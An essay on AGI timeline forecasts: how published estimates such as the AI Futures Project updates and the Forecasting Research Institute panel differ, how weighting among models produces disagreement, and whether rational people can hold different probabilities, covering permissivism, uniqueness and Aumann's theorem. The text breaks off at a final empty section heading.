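# Are AGI timeline forecasts useful for decisions when rational people weigh the same evidence differently?

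## The argument that AGI forecasts cannot guide action

An AGI timeline is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, though almost every forecaster words the definition differently. People consult timelines when deciding whether to start a long degree or take a job now, whether to fund research that needs ten years to produce results, and how soon a government should have emergency plans ready. Well-informed people who look at the same evidence give dates decades apart, so some observers conclude that the estimates cannot help anyone choose.

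### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest timeline is a point forecast, a single date. Usually the date is a median, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to come before it as after it. Sometimes it is the most likely year instead, which can be years away from the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. That November they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are consistent, because a forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other single year and still put more than half of the total on later years.

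A forecast distribution gives a probability for each possible arrival date, so readers can work out the median and the most likely year. Many forecasters publish only a median and a few percentiles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR described a forecast of this kind about a nearer event than AGI. METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In January 2026 the best system succeeded about half the time on five-hour tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March a newer system had reached about 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66), and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

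Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive in several ways. Surveys ask AI researchers or a panel of experts for dates and probabilities. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets combine the estimates of many participants, who can revise them at any time. Trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity to a level that the forecaster equates with AGI. For example, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, started with the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group admitted that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI. Other forecasters build models that try to represent causes. Older models estimate the computing power that AGI would need by analogy with the human brain,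 and newer ones simulate AI systems speeding up AI research.

Even the most mechanical of these forecasts involves judgement. For its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project ran one model with three methods for determining when AI could take over coding. Each author chose how much weight to give each method, then adjusted the combined result by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

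### Where the estimates stand

Estimates published in 2026 range from "already here" to the middle of the century. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

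The AI Futures Project does define its milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. This milestone, AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, is the closer of the two to AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

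*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by the Forecasting Research Institute's large panel. The panel includes experts (AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers) and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at prediction). AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

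It is easy to drop the "if" when repeating the headline. A person who held both of the experts' medians would give AGI a 40% probability by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about a 20% probability by 2039. By contrast, the AI Futures forecast gives close to even odds of AGI before 2028.

Some people with high expectations of AI also hold longer timelines. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were launching a company to automate all work when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them in 2025, and the opening part of the interview is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

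Some of the spread certainly comes from people forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. But definitions explain little of the gap between the AI Futures forecast and the expert panel's. Beating *top* experts is, if anything, a harder test of skill than beating the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures forecast puts it far sooner. The panel's price limit, its requirement that a majority agree, and the AI Futures assumption of no slowdown might account for several years of the gap, but it is hard to see how they account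 for twenty. Timing matters too, since the panel answered months before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures forecast in November.

### The argument in four steps

Critics of timelines have mostly offered pieces of the sceptical argument, which has no standard version. The pieces combine into the following argument.

1. Well-informed, careful people weigh the same evidence differently, and so reach different estimates.
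2. Nothing available before the event settles which weighting is right.
3. Differences of that size, or smaller, can change which action is best.
4. So nobody can read off from a forecast, above all from a single date, which action to choose.

Two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 41% and 20% respectively. Each must choose between a quick project and a slow one. The quick project yields 10 units of whatever they care about, whether or not AGI arrives. The slow project yields 14 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 and nothing if it has. Ana expects 0.59 × 14 = 8.26 units from the slow project, so she takes the quick one. Ben expects 0.80 × 14 = 11.2, so he takes the slow one. They choose differently even though they have read the same papers, want the same thing and have made no arithmetic mistakes. Their forecasts are also much closer together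 than the AI Futures forecasts are to that of the median expert on the panel.

Disagreement among real forecasters is good evidence for step 1. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives dates for the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, although they built a model together and feed it the same data. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people who share a background, an employer and a body of evidence still frequently disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

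Step 2 needs more care, because evidence keeps arriving and forecasters do respond to it. In the autumn of 2026 METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. All the forecasters in the November update moved towards earlier dates. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of that size by November. So a forecast can fail visibly well before AGI. But Lifland and colleagues considered possible explanations, some about the model's settings and some about its structure, and could not reach strong conclusions about which was to blame. This is roughly the situation step 2 describes, in which evidence may lead everyone to revise in the same direction but leave open how far each of them should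 go.

The philosopher Toby Ord observes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people define AGI so vaguely that, even after it has arrived by their own definitions, they might struggle to name the year. This fits rather well with Brockman's suggestion that people may eventually look back on the present period as the time when AGI was created. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a verdict despite the vagueness by ruling that AGI exists when most of the panel agrees it does.

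Step 3 is only the claim that such differences *can* change the best action. The example of Ana and Ben proves this, but showing that they usually do would take much more. A reader who takes "can" to mean "usually" will read the conclusion as broader than the steps support.

The conclusion could mean only that a forecast does not determine an action by itself, which is true of every forecast and so not very interesting. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical AGI forecasts and still act differently, because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk. The more interesting reading is that a forecast fails to guide even someone who knows exactly what they want and what they can do. This is not obviously true of Ana, who can use her 41% forecast to choose the quick project. Her difficulty starts when she notices that Ben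 is as careful as she is and asks why she should act on her number rather than his. A funder with no view of their own, who hears from both and must back one project, is worse off. The argument is therefore strongest for people who rely on other people's forecasts, which includes most people who use forecasts.

Such people often receive only a date, which is why step 4 singles out dates. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, so the article used one phrase for two medians more than two years apart. By April both medians had moved earlier by more than a year, and by November the whole group thought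 the Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027. Anyone who had planned around the January date would have had to reconsider the plan twice that year.

### Relatives of the argument

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Against AGI Timelines* (2023) makes an early, related argument. Landau-Taylor used the history of technology to argue that people cannot predict when inventions of this kind will arrive. Early theorists of spaceflight described some machines that engineers later built and many that nobody has built. Landau-Taylor also considers the arguments for a distant AGI as weak as those for a near one. This objection concerns accuracy, so it would apply even if every forecaster agreed. It is a stronger objection to confident dates than to probabilities. Someone who says "41% by the end of 2030" has not claimed to know when AGI will come, and a person with very little evidence may still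 have to act on a best guess.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had foreseen nuclear chain reactions, wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The page grants that the date "would have been very valuable information". The example therefore suggests that timing can matter a great deal to a decision, as step 3 requires, but also that a warning without a date can still be worth sending.

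### The opposite complaint

Some people who work on AI policy object that timelines hardly change what anyone should do. They argue that someone campaigning for a halt to AI development would do so whether AGI were four years away or fifteen, and that a plan overturned by every new estimate was too fragile anyway. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. They recommend that investment in innovation continue whatever people believe about timelines, and that labour policy respond to job losses as they appear. But the date still matters for much of the preparation they recommend, which they say would have to happen in radically less time if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right.

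People sometimes make both complaints about timelines in the same conversation, since both conclude that forecasts are not useful, but they cannot both be true of the same decision. According to the four-step argument, the best action is so sensitive to the probability that disagreement between careful people leaves the choice unsettled. According to the opposite complaint, the best action is the same across the whole disputed range. If so, step 3 is false for that decision, and the disagreement between Ana and Ben does not affect what to do. Each complaint may well be right about some decisions. To dismiss forecasts altogether, a critic would have to show that one or the other applies to every decision.

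A small change to the example produces a decision that falls under neither. Suppose the slow project yields 30 instead of 14 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Ana now expects 17.7 from it and Ben expects 24, so both prefer it to the quick project's certain 10. A newcomer who assumed an 80% chance of AGI by then would expect only 6 from the slow project and choose the quick one. If the newcomer learned that two careful forecasters put the chance at 41% and 20%, and adopted any figure between those, the slow project would become the better choice, even though Ana and Ben still disagree about the number.

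## How the same evidence leads to different dates

Ana and Ben can read the same papers and still reach 41% and 20% because forecasters rarely rely on a single line of argument. A forecaster usually considers several models of what drives AI progress, each of which leads to a different forecast, and has to decide how much to trust each one. Those decisions make up a weighting scheme.

Put exactly, the probability that a person gives to AGI by some date t is

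P(AGI by t) = w₁ × p₁(t) + w₂ × p₂(t) + … + wₙ × pₙ(t)

Here p₁(t) is the probability of AGI by t if the first model is right, and the weight w₁ is the person's probability that it is right. The other terms work the same way, and the weights add up to 1.

### Working out 41% and 20%

Suppose Ana and Ben both take three models seriously. Trend extrapolation gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A model that stresses bottlenecks, such as scarce data or slow experiments, gives 15%. A model based only on how long ambitious inventions have tended to take in the past gives 5%.

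Ana gives the three models weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so her probability is 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 41%. Ben's weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the same calculation gives him 20%. They agree on every number inside the models, so the entire 21-point gap comes from the weights. If the three models had given similar answers, the weights would hardly have mattered.

Weights should change as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence if that model is right, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a new AI system finishes much longer tasks than its predecessors, and Ana and Ben agree that this was twice as likely under the trend model as under either of the others. Ana's weight on the trend model rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and Ben's from 0.2 to a third. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2030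 rises to about 48%, and his to about 27%. Both probabilities have risen by about seven points, so Ana and Ben are still about as far apart as before.

More evidence of the same strength does bring them together, though slowly at first:

| Pieces of evidence | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 20% | 21 |
| 1 | 48% | 27% | 21 |
| 2 | 53% | 35% | 18 |
| 3 | 56% | 43% | 13 |
| 4 | 58% | 50% | 8 |
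| 5 | 59% | 54% | 5 |

The odds explain this pattern. Ana starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the trend model and Ben with odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence doubles both, so Ana's odds are always six times Ben's. But once the odds reach 48 to 1 and 8 to 1, Ana and Ben both strongly favour the trend model, and their forecasts are close to its 60%. They make the same choice before their forecasts get that close. After two pieces of evidence, Ben expects only 0.65 × 14 = 9.1 units from the slow project and switches to the quick one, although their forecasts are still 18 points apart.

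This convergence depends on three generous assumptions. The five pieces of evidence have to be independent, and five benchmark records set by one new system are not. Each model's forecast has to stay at 60%, 15% or 5%, but real forecasters revise their models as well as the weights they give them. Ana and Ben also have to agree on how strongly the evidence favours each model. If Ben thinks the bottleneck model predicted the new system's performance as well as the trend model did, the first piece of evidence moves his forecast only to 24%, and the gap between him and Ana widens to 24 points. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine the weights people start with, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever could.

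Real forecasts can move much as the first rows of the table do. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder both moved earlier between January and April 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Each median had moved by about two years since January, and the gap between them was still about two years. Only METR's far more surprising report in the autumn led both to forecast the same year for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

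### What counts as an attempt to build AGI

Ana and Ben's third model has a real counterpart. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works out how probable AGI should seem to someone who knows little more than that people have tried to build it for decades without success. It defines AGI as a program that performs virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

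Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After N failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(N + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies the rule to the 65 years between 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, and 2021, and gets a 1 in 67 chance of AGI, or about 1.5%, for the following year. But at the time of the conference, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Few major technologies arrive in the first year of research, and the rule makes no allowance for this.

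Davidson therefore generalised the rule so that it took four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first trial;
- a number of "virtual successes", which controls how slowly that estimate falls as failures accumulate;
- the date from which failures count;
- the definition of a trial.

A first-trial chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures if a forecaster assumes one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 if the forecaster assumes ten.

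The first-trial chance matters most, and nobody can observe it. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. These classes included technologies that a scientific field had openly set out to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. A forecaster who thinks AGI belongs with the quicker successes will choose a higher number. If each calendar year since 1956 is a trial, a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 implies about a 1.5% probability of AGI by 2036. A chance of 1 in 300 implies about 4%, and 1 in 100 about 9%.

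The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson treated each calendar year as a trial, his central estimate for 2036 was 4%. It rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI, and to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. Research effort and computing power were growing by much more than 1% a year, so a single year contains many trials under those definitions. Davidson weighted the three definitions equally, which gives an average of 9%. His overall estimate, which also included some extensions of the method, was about 8%. Other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

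The history of AI does not settle which definition is right, so the equal weights were a judgement. Davidson also explained in the report, which Open Philanthropy published, that he sometimes constrained the inputs to fit his sense of a reasonable final probability. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but it means two people with different hunches about the answer may choose different inputs.

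The method deliberately leaves out how close AI is to AGI. According to Epoch AI, Davidson saw this as a weakness because it made the near-term probabilities too high when AI systems were still far from AGI. After the progress of the past five years, the same omission probably makes those probabilities too low. Ana could reasonably cite this to justify her weight of only 0.1. Ben could answer that people in many fields have felt close to a breakthrough, and that he uses the historical record because it doesn't depend on that feeling.

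Epoch AI's *Literature review of TAI timelines* puts subjective weights on published forecasts of transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and combines the forecasts. According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which is based on the human brain, had a median of 2052. The forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043, and Davidson's method did not reach 50% until after 2100. Anyone who trusted historical base rates more than models of AI's inner workings would have reached a much later date. Epoch AI's researchers added that their weights did not necessarily match their overall views, so even explicit weights can leave out part of a person's judgement.

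### Guesses inside the models

In the example, Ana and Ben both accept each model's output. Real forecasters often disagree about the outputs too, because somebody has to choose the numbers that go into a model. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, it said that data supported only some of the parameters and that the rest were "intuitive guesses".

One of those guesses can outweigh nearly everything else. The model projects METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete. One parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In a milder test of his own forecast, Kokotajlo replaced the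 accelerating trend with a steady exponential one and kept everything else fixed, which moved the date five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent systems, about four months, the date became 2030. All of these versions fit the existing data reasonably well.

By August the group preferred to work from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version needs only three numbers, but each takes considerable judgement. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, meaning engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. He assumed that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

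Estimates of the current uplift varied widely. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, though staff of an AI company may well exaggerate. The same calculation would have given the spring of 2029 if Kokotajlo had used 1.2, and the autumn of 2027 if he had used 4. The surveys also suggested that the excess was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that it took longer.

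In the August update, the three weighted methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which somewhat surprised the AI Futures Project. Weights make little difference when the models agree, so most of the two-year gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland must have come from the parameters they chose and the adjustments they made to the results. Lifland, for instance, moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, which in the formula amounts to putting some weight on a model he could not describe.

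A simpler model still depends on guesses. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's research note, built a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and described its inputs as "basically educated guesses". In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. That date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to take over each further share of the work. It fell after 2036 only when both values were high.

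From this and similar exercises, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down. The agreement among models is evidence that should make forecasters who expect AGI in the 2050s less confident. But Ben, who puts a lot of weight on bottlenecks, thinks progress may well stall, so this evidence may not settle his disagreement with Ana.

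### Two colleagues compare their reasons

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed their disagreement in a conversation recorded in 2025, when both worked at Epoch AI. Erdil had the longest timelines among their colleagues, and Barnett had some of the shortest. They compared their estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

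Some of the gap existed before they worked on AI. Before looking into the subject, Erdil might have said that growth of 30% a year was 200 years off, whereas Barnett would have expected it late in the 21st century. Barnett suggested that they had started from different priors and updated in the same way ever since, and Erdil thought this might be right. Erdil had shortened his forecast for an AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted.

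They also drew different conclusions from facts that neither disputed. By early 2025 AI systems ranked among the best competitive programmers, yet they failed at simple tasks. Erdil described a puzzle in which one of several numbered files contains a password. The AI learns that if any file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too, and it pays a dollar for every command. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even models built for complex reasoning opened files at random. Barnett had seen an AI agent he wanted to use for routine computer work get stuck looking at the same content over and over.

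For Erdil, failures like these showed that AI lacked abilities that almost every job needs, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change. He expected those abilities to be harder to build than mathematical skill, because evolution has had a very long time to perfect what nearly all humans do well, while there has been little selection for chess or algebra. He noted that chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements, to go from club player to world champion. Human brains differ by far less than that, so evolution must have left chess skill largely to chance.

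Barnett paid more attention to how quickly AI had overcome supposed limits: game-playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s. If only a few such areas remained, AI would get through them in about 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that computing power had grown about a billionfold over that period and could not do so again. He also thought that people had always underestimated how many areas were left, because each success exposed a weakness that people had overlooked.

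In terms of Bayes' rule, Barnett and Erdil disagreed about how likely the evidence was under each model. If only a few obstacles remain, we would expect AI to master mathematics quickly. Erdil would expect much the same if dozens remained, so he saw AI's success at mathematics as only weak evidence that few remain, while Barnett saw it as strong evidence. Two people who differ in this way can see the same results for years without their views getting much closer.

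Erdil's numbers also show that someone can have long timelines without dismissing the case for short ones. He gave a 20–25% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by 2030 if computing power is the main driver of progress, and about 15% overall. If his other models gave almost no chance of this by 2030, he must have put 60–75% probability on computing power being the main driver. His median was decades away because he spread the remaining probability over a long tail of possible difficulties.

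Erdil named evidence that would change his mind, such as rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency, or success at Pokémon games for which the AI had never seen a guide. Events since the conversation have favoured Barnett. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI progressed faster over the following 18 months than almost everyone had expected. Software agents have learned to complete much longer tasks. Erdil would have to count this as more than another beaten benchmark, since long tasks demand some of the planning he thought was missing. But neither he nor Barnett can tell from it how many obstacles remain outside software.

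### Disagreements that only look like different weights

Two people can weigh evidence the same way and still give different dates. They may define AGI differently, one may know something the other does not, or one may have made a mistake. These causes are worth checking for first, because people can fix them without changing how they weigh evidence.

One person's forecasts can differ depending on how AGI is defined. Barnett's median for the necessary capabilities was 10 to 15 years away, but his median for economic growth of 30% a year was about 20 years away, because he was only 70–80% sure that human-level AI would produce such growth. Colleagues can also forecast different things without noticing. Until August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their published materials implied that the dates did,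 but some members had explicitly assumed the opposite, so some of their disagreement may have come from answering different questions. They then agreed to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Private information is harder for readers to check. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said that some things he knew but could not share pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates. A reader comparing his forecast with Lifland's then could not tell how much of the difference came from that information and how much from his judgement of the public evidence.

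Errors can go unnoticed in a published model for months. The model behind *AI 2027*, run with its middle settings, predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027. The group's replacement, released in December 2025, predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model assumed, without its makers realising, that software research would not get harder as the easy discoveries ran out. It also exaggerated the speed-up from early systems. Half of that exaggeration came from a bug, and the other half from the group's method of filling in intermediate values, a judgement it later considered too optimistic. Altogether, the improvements to the model changed the group's views more than that year's new evidence did.

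Then in November 2026, the evidence from METR led the group to expect 2027 again, close to the faulty model's date. The group was still right to fix the bug. Finding a mistake in the reasoning behind a date removes a reason to believe it, but the date may still be about right.

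## Whether two rational people can end up with different probabilities

Ana reached 41% and Ben reached 20% from the same evidence, so someone could object that they can't both be rational. If that objection is right, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and a funder choosing between their forecasts only needs to find out who.

For about twenty years, philosophers have debated whether rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, mostly using examples about juries, dinosaurs and religious belief. Economists and statisticians studied the question earlier and proved theorems about when rational people must agree.

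### One right answer or several

Uniqueness is the view that, for any body of evidence and any claim, only one degree of belief is rational. Permissivism is the opposing view that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one degree of belief. A single exception would refute uniqueness, so permissivists can accept that many questions have only one rational answer. They still have to argue that the date of AGI isn't one of those questions.

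Many people at first reject uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports only one probability, because nobody could work out that probability to several decimal places. Titelbaum and Kopec's *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* points out that this isn't a deep objection, because a defender of uniqueness can still call someone rational for getting close. If the evidence supports exactly 30%, an estimate of 28% could count as rational, but it would take a lot of leeway to excuse both 41% and 20%.

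A common argument for permissivism starts from disagreements among experts. In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield uses Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems wrong to conclude that everyone outside one camp is irrational. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, since even jurors who hear the same testimony have had different life experiences. Schoenfield replies that most of those differences are irrelevant, just as having shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio doesn't make someone more knowledgeable about dinosaurs.

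This reply is weaker for AGI because many forecasters have spent hundreds of hours using AI systems, and what they noticed is relevant but hard to pass on. Some forecasters who seem to weigh the same evidence differently may therefore have different evidence, which is consistent with uniqueness. Ana and Ben are a clearer case than any real pair because the example stipulates that they have the same evidence.

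A second argument against uniqueness is that it is hard to say what would make one exact number correct. General principles, such as preferring simpler explanations, rule out some beliefs without singling out one. Suppose someone sees a series of ravens, all of them black. Schoenfield observes that if uniqueness is true, there must be an exact number of ravens, perhaps 28, at which it first becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would settle such cases, but the project failed. Defenders of uniqueness may then have to say that the right number is a fact with no further explanation.

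Titelbaum makes a related argument using the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if people first observe it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first seen after that date. We can't use observations to choose which description to project into the future, because we need to have chosen one before we can say what the observations support. AGI forecasters face a less contrived version of this problem when a steady trend and an accelerating one fit the same data.

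Titelbaum and Kopec conclude that, outside cases of strict proof, evidence often supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, that method is the prior, which determines how the person would respond to any evidence. Permissivists think several priors can be rational. This seems plausible for AGI, because it is hard to name a principle of rationality that determines what Davidson should count as an attempt to build it.

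### The charge of arbitrariness

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) is the best-known defence of uniqueness. White imagines a case in which the evidence permits someone either to believe a claim or to deny it. The person could study the evidence or take one of two pills at random, one that makes them believe the claim and one that makes them deny it. Studying the evidence is surely the better way to find the truth, but White asks what advantage it has over taking a pill if both beliefs are rational.

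The same worry applies to weighting schemes. Suppose Ana trusts trend extrapolation because people in her first job did, and Ben trusts the historical record because he studied under a historian. If both schemes are rational, each of them seems to hold their forecast because of an accident of biography. Richard Feldman, another defender of uniqueness, adds that once two people have openly discussed their different starting points, each needs a reason to prefer their own.

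Schoenfield answers that people can trust their own standards of evidence, because having such standards partly means thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. Ana would therefore refuse a pill that might give her a belief her standards don't support, and also one that would change her standards.

We can calculate what this trust amounts to by scoring each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting AGI by the end of 2030 as 1 and no AGI by then as 0. Lower scores are better. By Ana's probabilities, her own forecast has an expected score of 0.242 and Ben's has 0.286. By Ben's probabilities, his forecast has an expected score of 0.160 and hers has 0.204. Each therefore expects to be more accurate than the other by 0.044.

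This explains why Ana doesn't regard her forecast as a coin toss, but it gives Ben no reason to adopt it. Schoenfield accepts that people have no reason to trust their standards that doesn't depend on those standards, but she argues that the same is true of defenders of uniqueness. They think only one set of standards is rational, but they have to rely on their own standards to explain why it should be theirs.

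Titelbaum and Kopec instead reply that an arbitrary choice among methods does harm only if many of the methods are unreliable. If a bin contains both red and green jellybeans, it doesn't follow that half of them are red. Similarly, two rational methods can disagree about a question even when most rational methods usually lead to the truth.

Titelbaum and Kopec illustrate this with a "Reasoning Room". Ten people have the same evidence but reason about it differently. On every question, nine reach the correct answer and one reaches the opposite. Nobody can predict who the exception will be, and in the long run each person is wrong 10% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think each person may rationally believe their own answer while knowing that somebody in the room disagrees. Reasoning gives each of them a 90% chance of being right, whereas White's pill would give them 50%.

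The example answers White's general charge, since these people have good reason to rely on methods they acquired by chance. It gives less support to AGI forecasters. The people in the room know their record, but forecasters have had no earlier arrivals of AGI on which to test how they weigh evidence, and they don't know how many of the available methods are reliable.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out Ana and Ben's disagreement. Suppose two people have the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge. That is, each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Then their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

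Suppose Ana and Ben had both started with a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. Each then reads a different confidential report. The evidence in Ana's report is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, so her odds rise to 2 to 3, or 40%. The evidence in Ben's is only three-quarters as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, so his odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. The two reports are independent in the sense that if we knew whether AGI would arrive by then, reading one wouldn't help us predict what the other contains.

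Ana and Ben now tell each other only their probabilities. Ben knows that Ana started at 1 to 3, so he can work out that the report she read doubled her odds. He doubles his own, which brings him to 1 to 2. Ana works out that the report Ben read multiplied his odds by three-quarters, does the same to hers, and also reaches 1 to 2. Both are now at 33%, the same probability they would have reached by reading both reports, and both choose the quick project.

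Kelly explains in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) that results like Aumann's rest on the idea that another person's opinion can be a clue to evidence one hasn't seen. In the original example, Ben has already seen all of Ana's evidence and knows that she weighs it differently, so her 41% gives him no new information.

The common prior assumption fails here. If two people have updated on the same evidence by Bayes' rule and still give the models different weights, they must have had different priors. A disagreement like Erdil and Barnett's, about how strongly AI's success at mathematics supports short timelines, is also a difference in priors, because a full prior includes the probability of each possible result under each model. Kelly therefore concludes that the theorem covers only people who would agree if they had the same evidence. Later researchers relaxed some of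 Aumann's other assumptions, but none found a way to do without the common prior.

Many economists follow John Harsanyi in assuming that rational people have different probabilities only when they have different information. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris argued that rationality doesn't require this assumption. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another, but the theory leaves open which probabilities the person starts with, called priors. Economists readily accept that two rational people can have different tastes, and Morris asked why they are so reluctant to accept different priors.

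A defender of uniqueness could answer that the standard theory must leave something out, because evidence bears on probabilities in a way that it doesn't bear on tastes. That may be right, but this answer uses uniqueness to justify the common prior, so Aumann's theorem can't then serve as a separate argument for uniqueness.

### Agreement without a deadline

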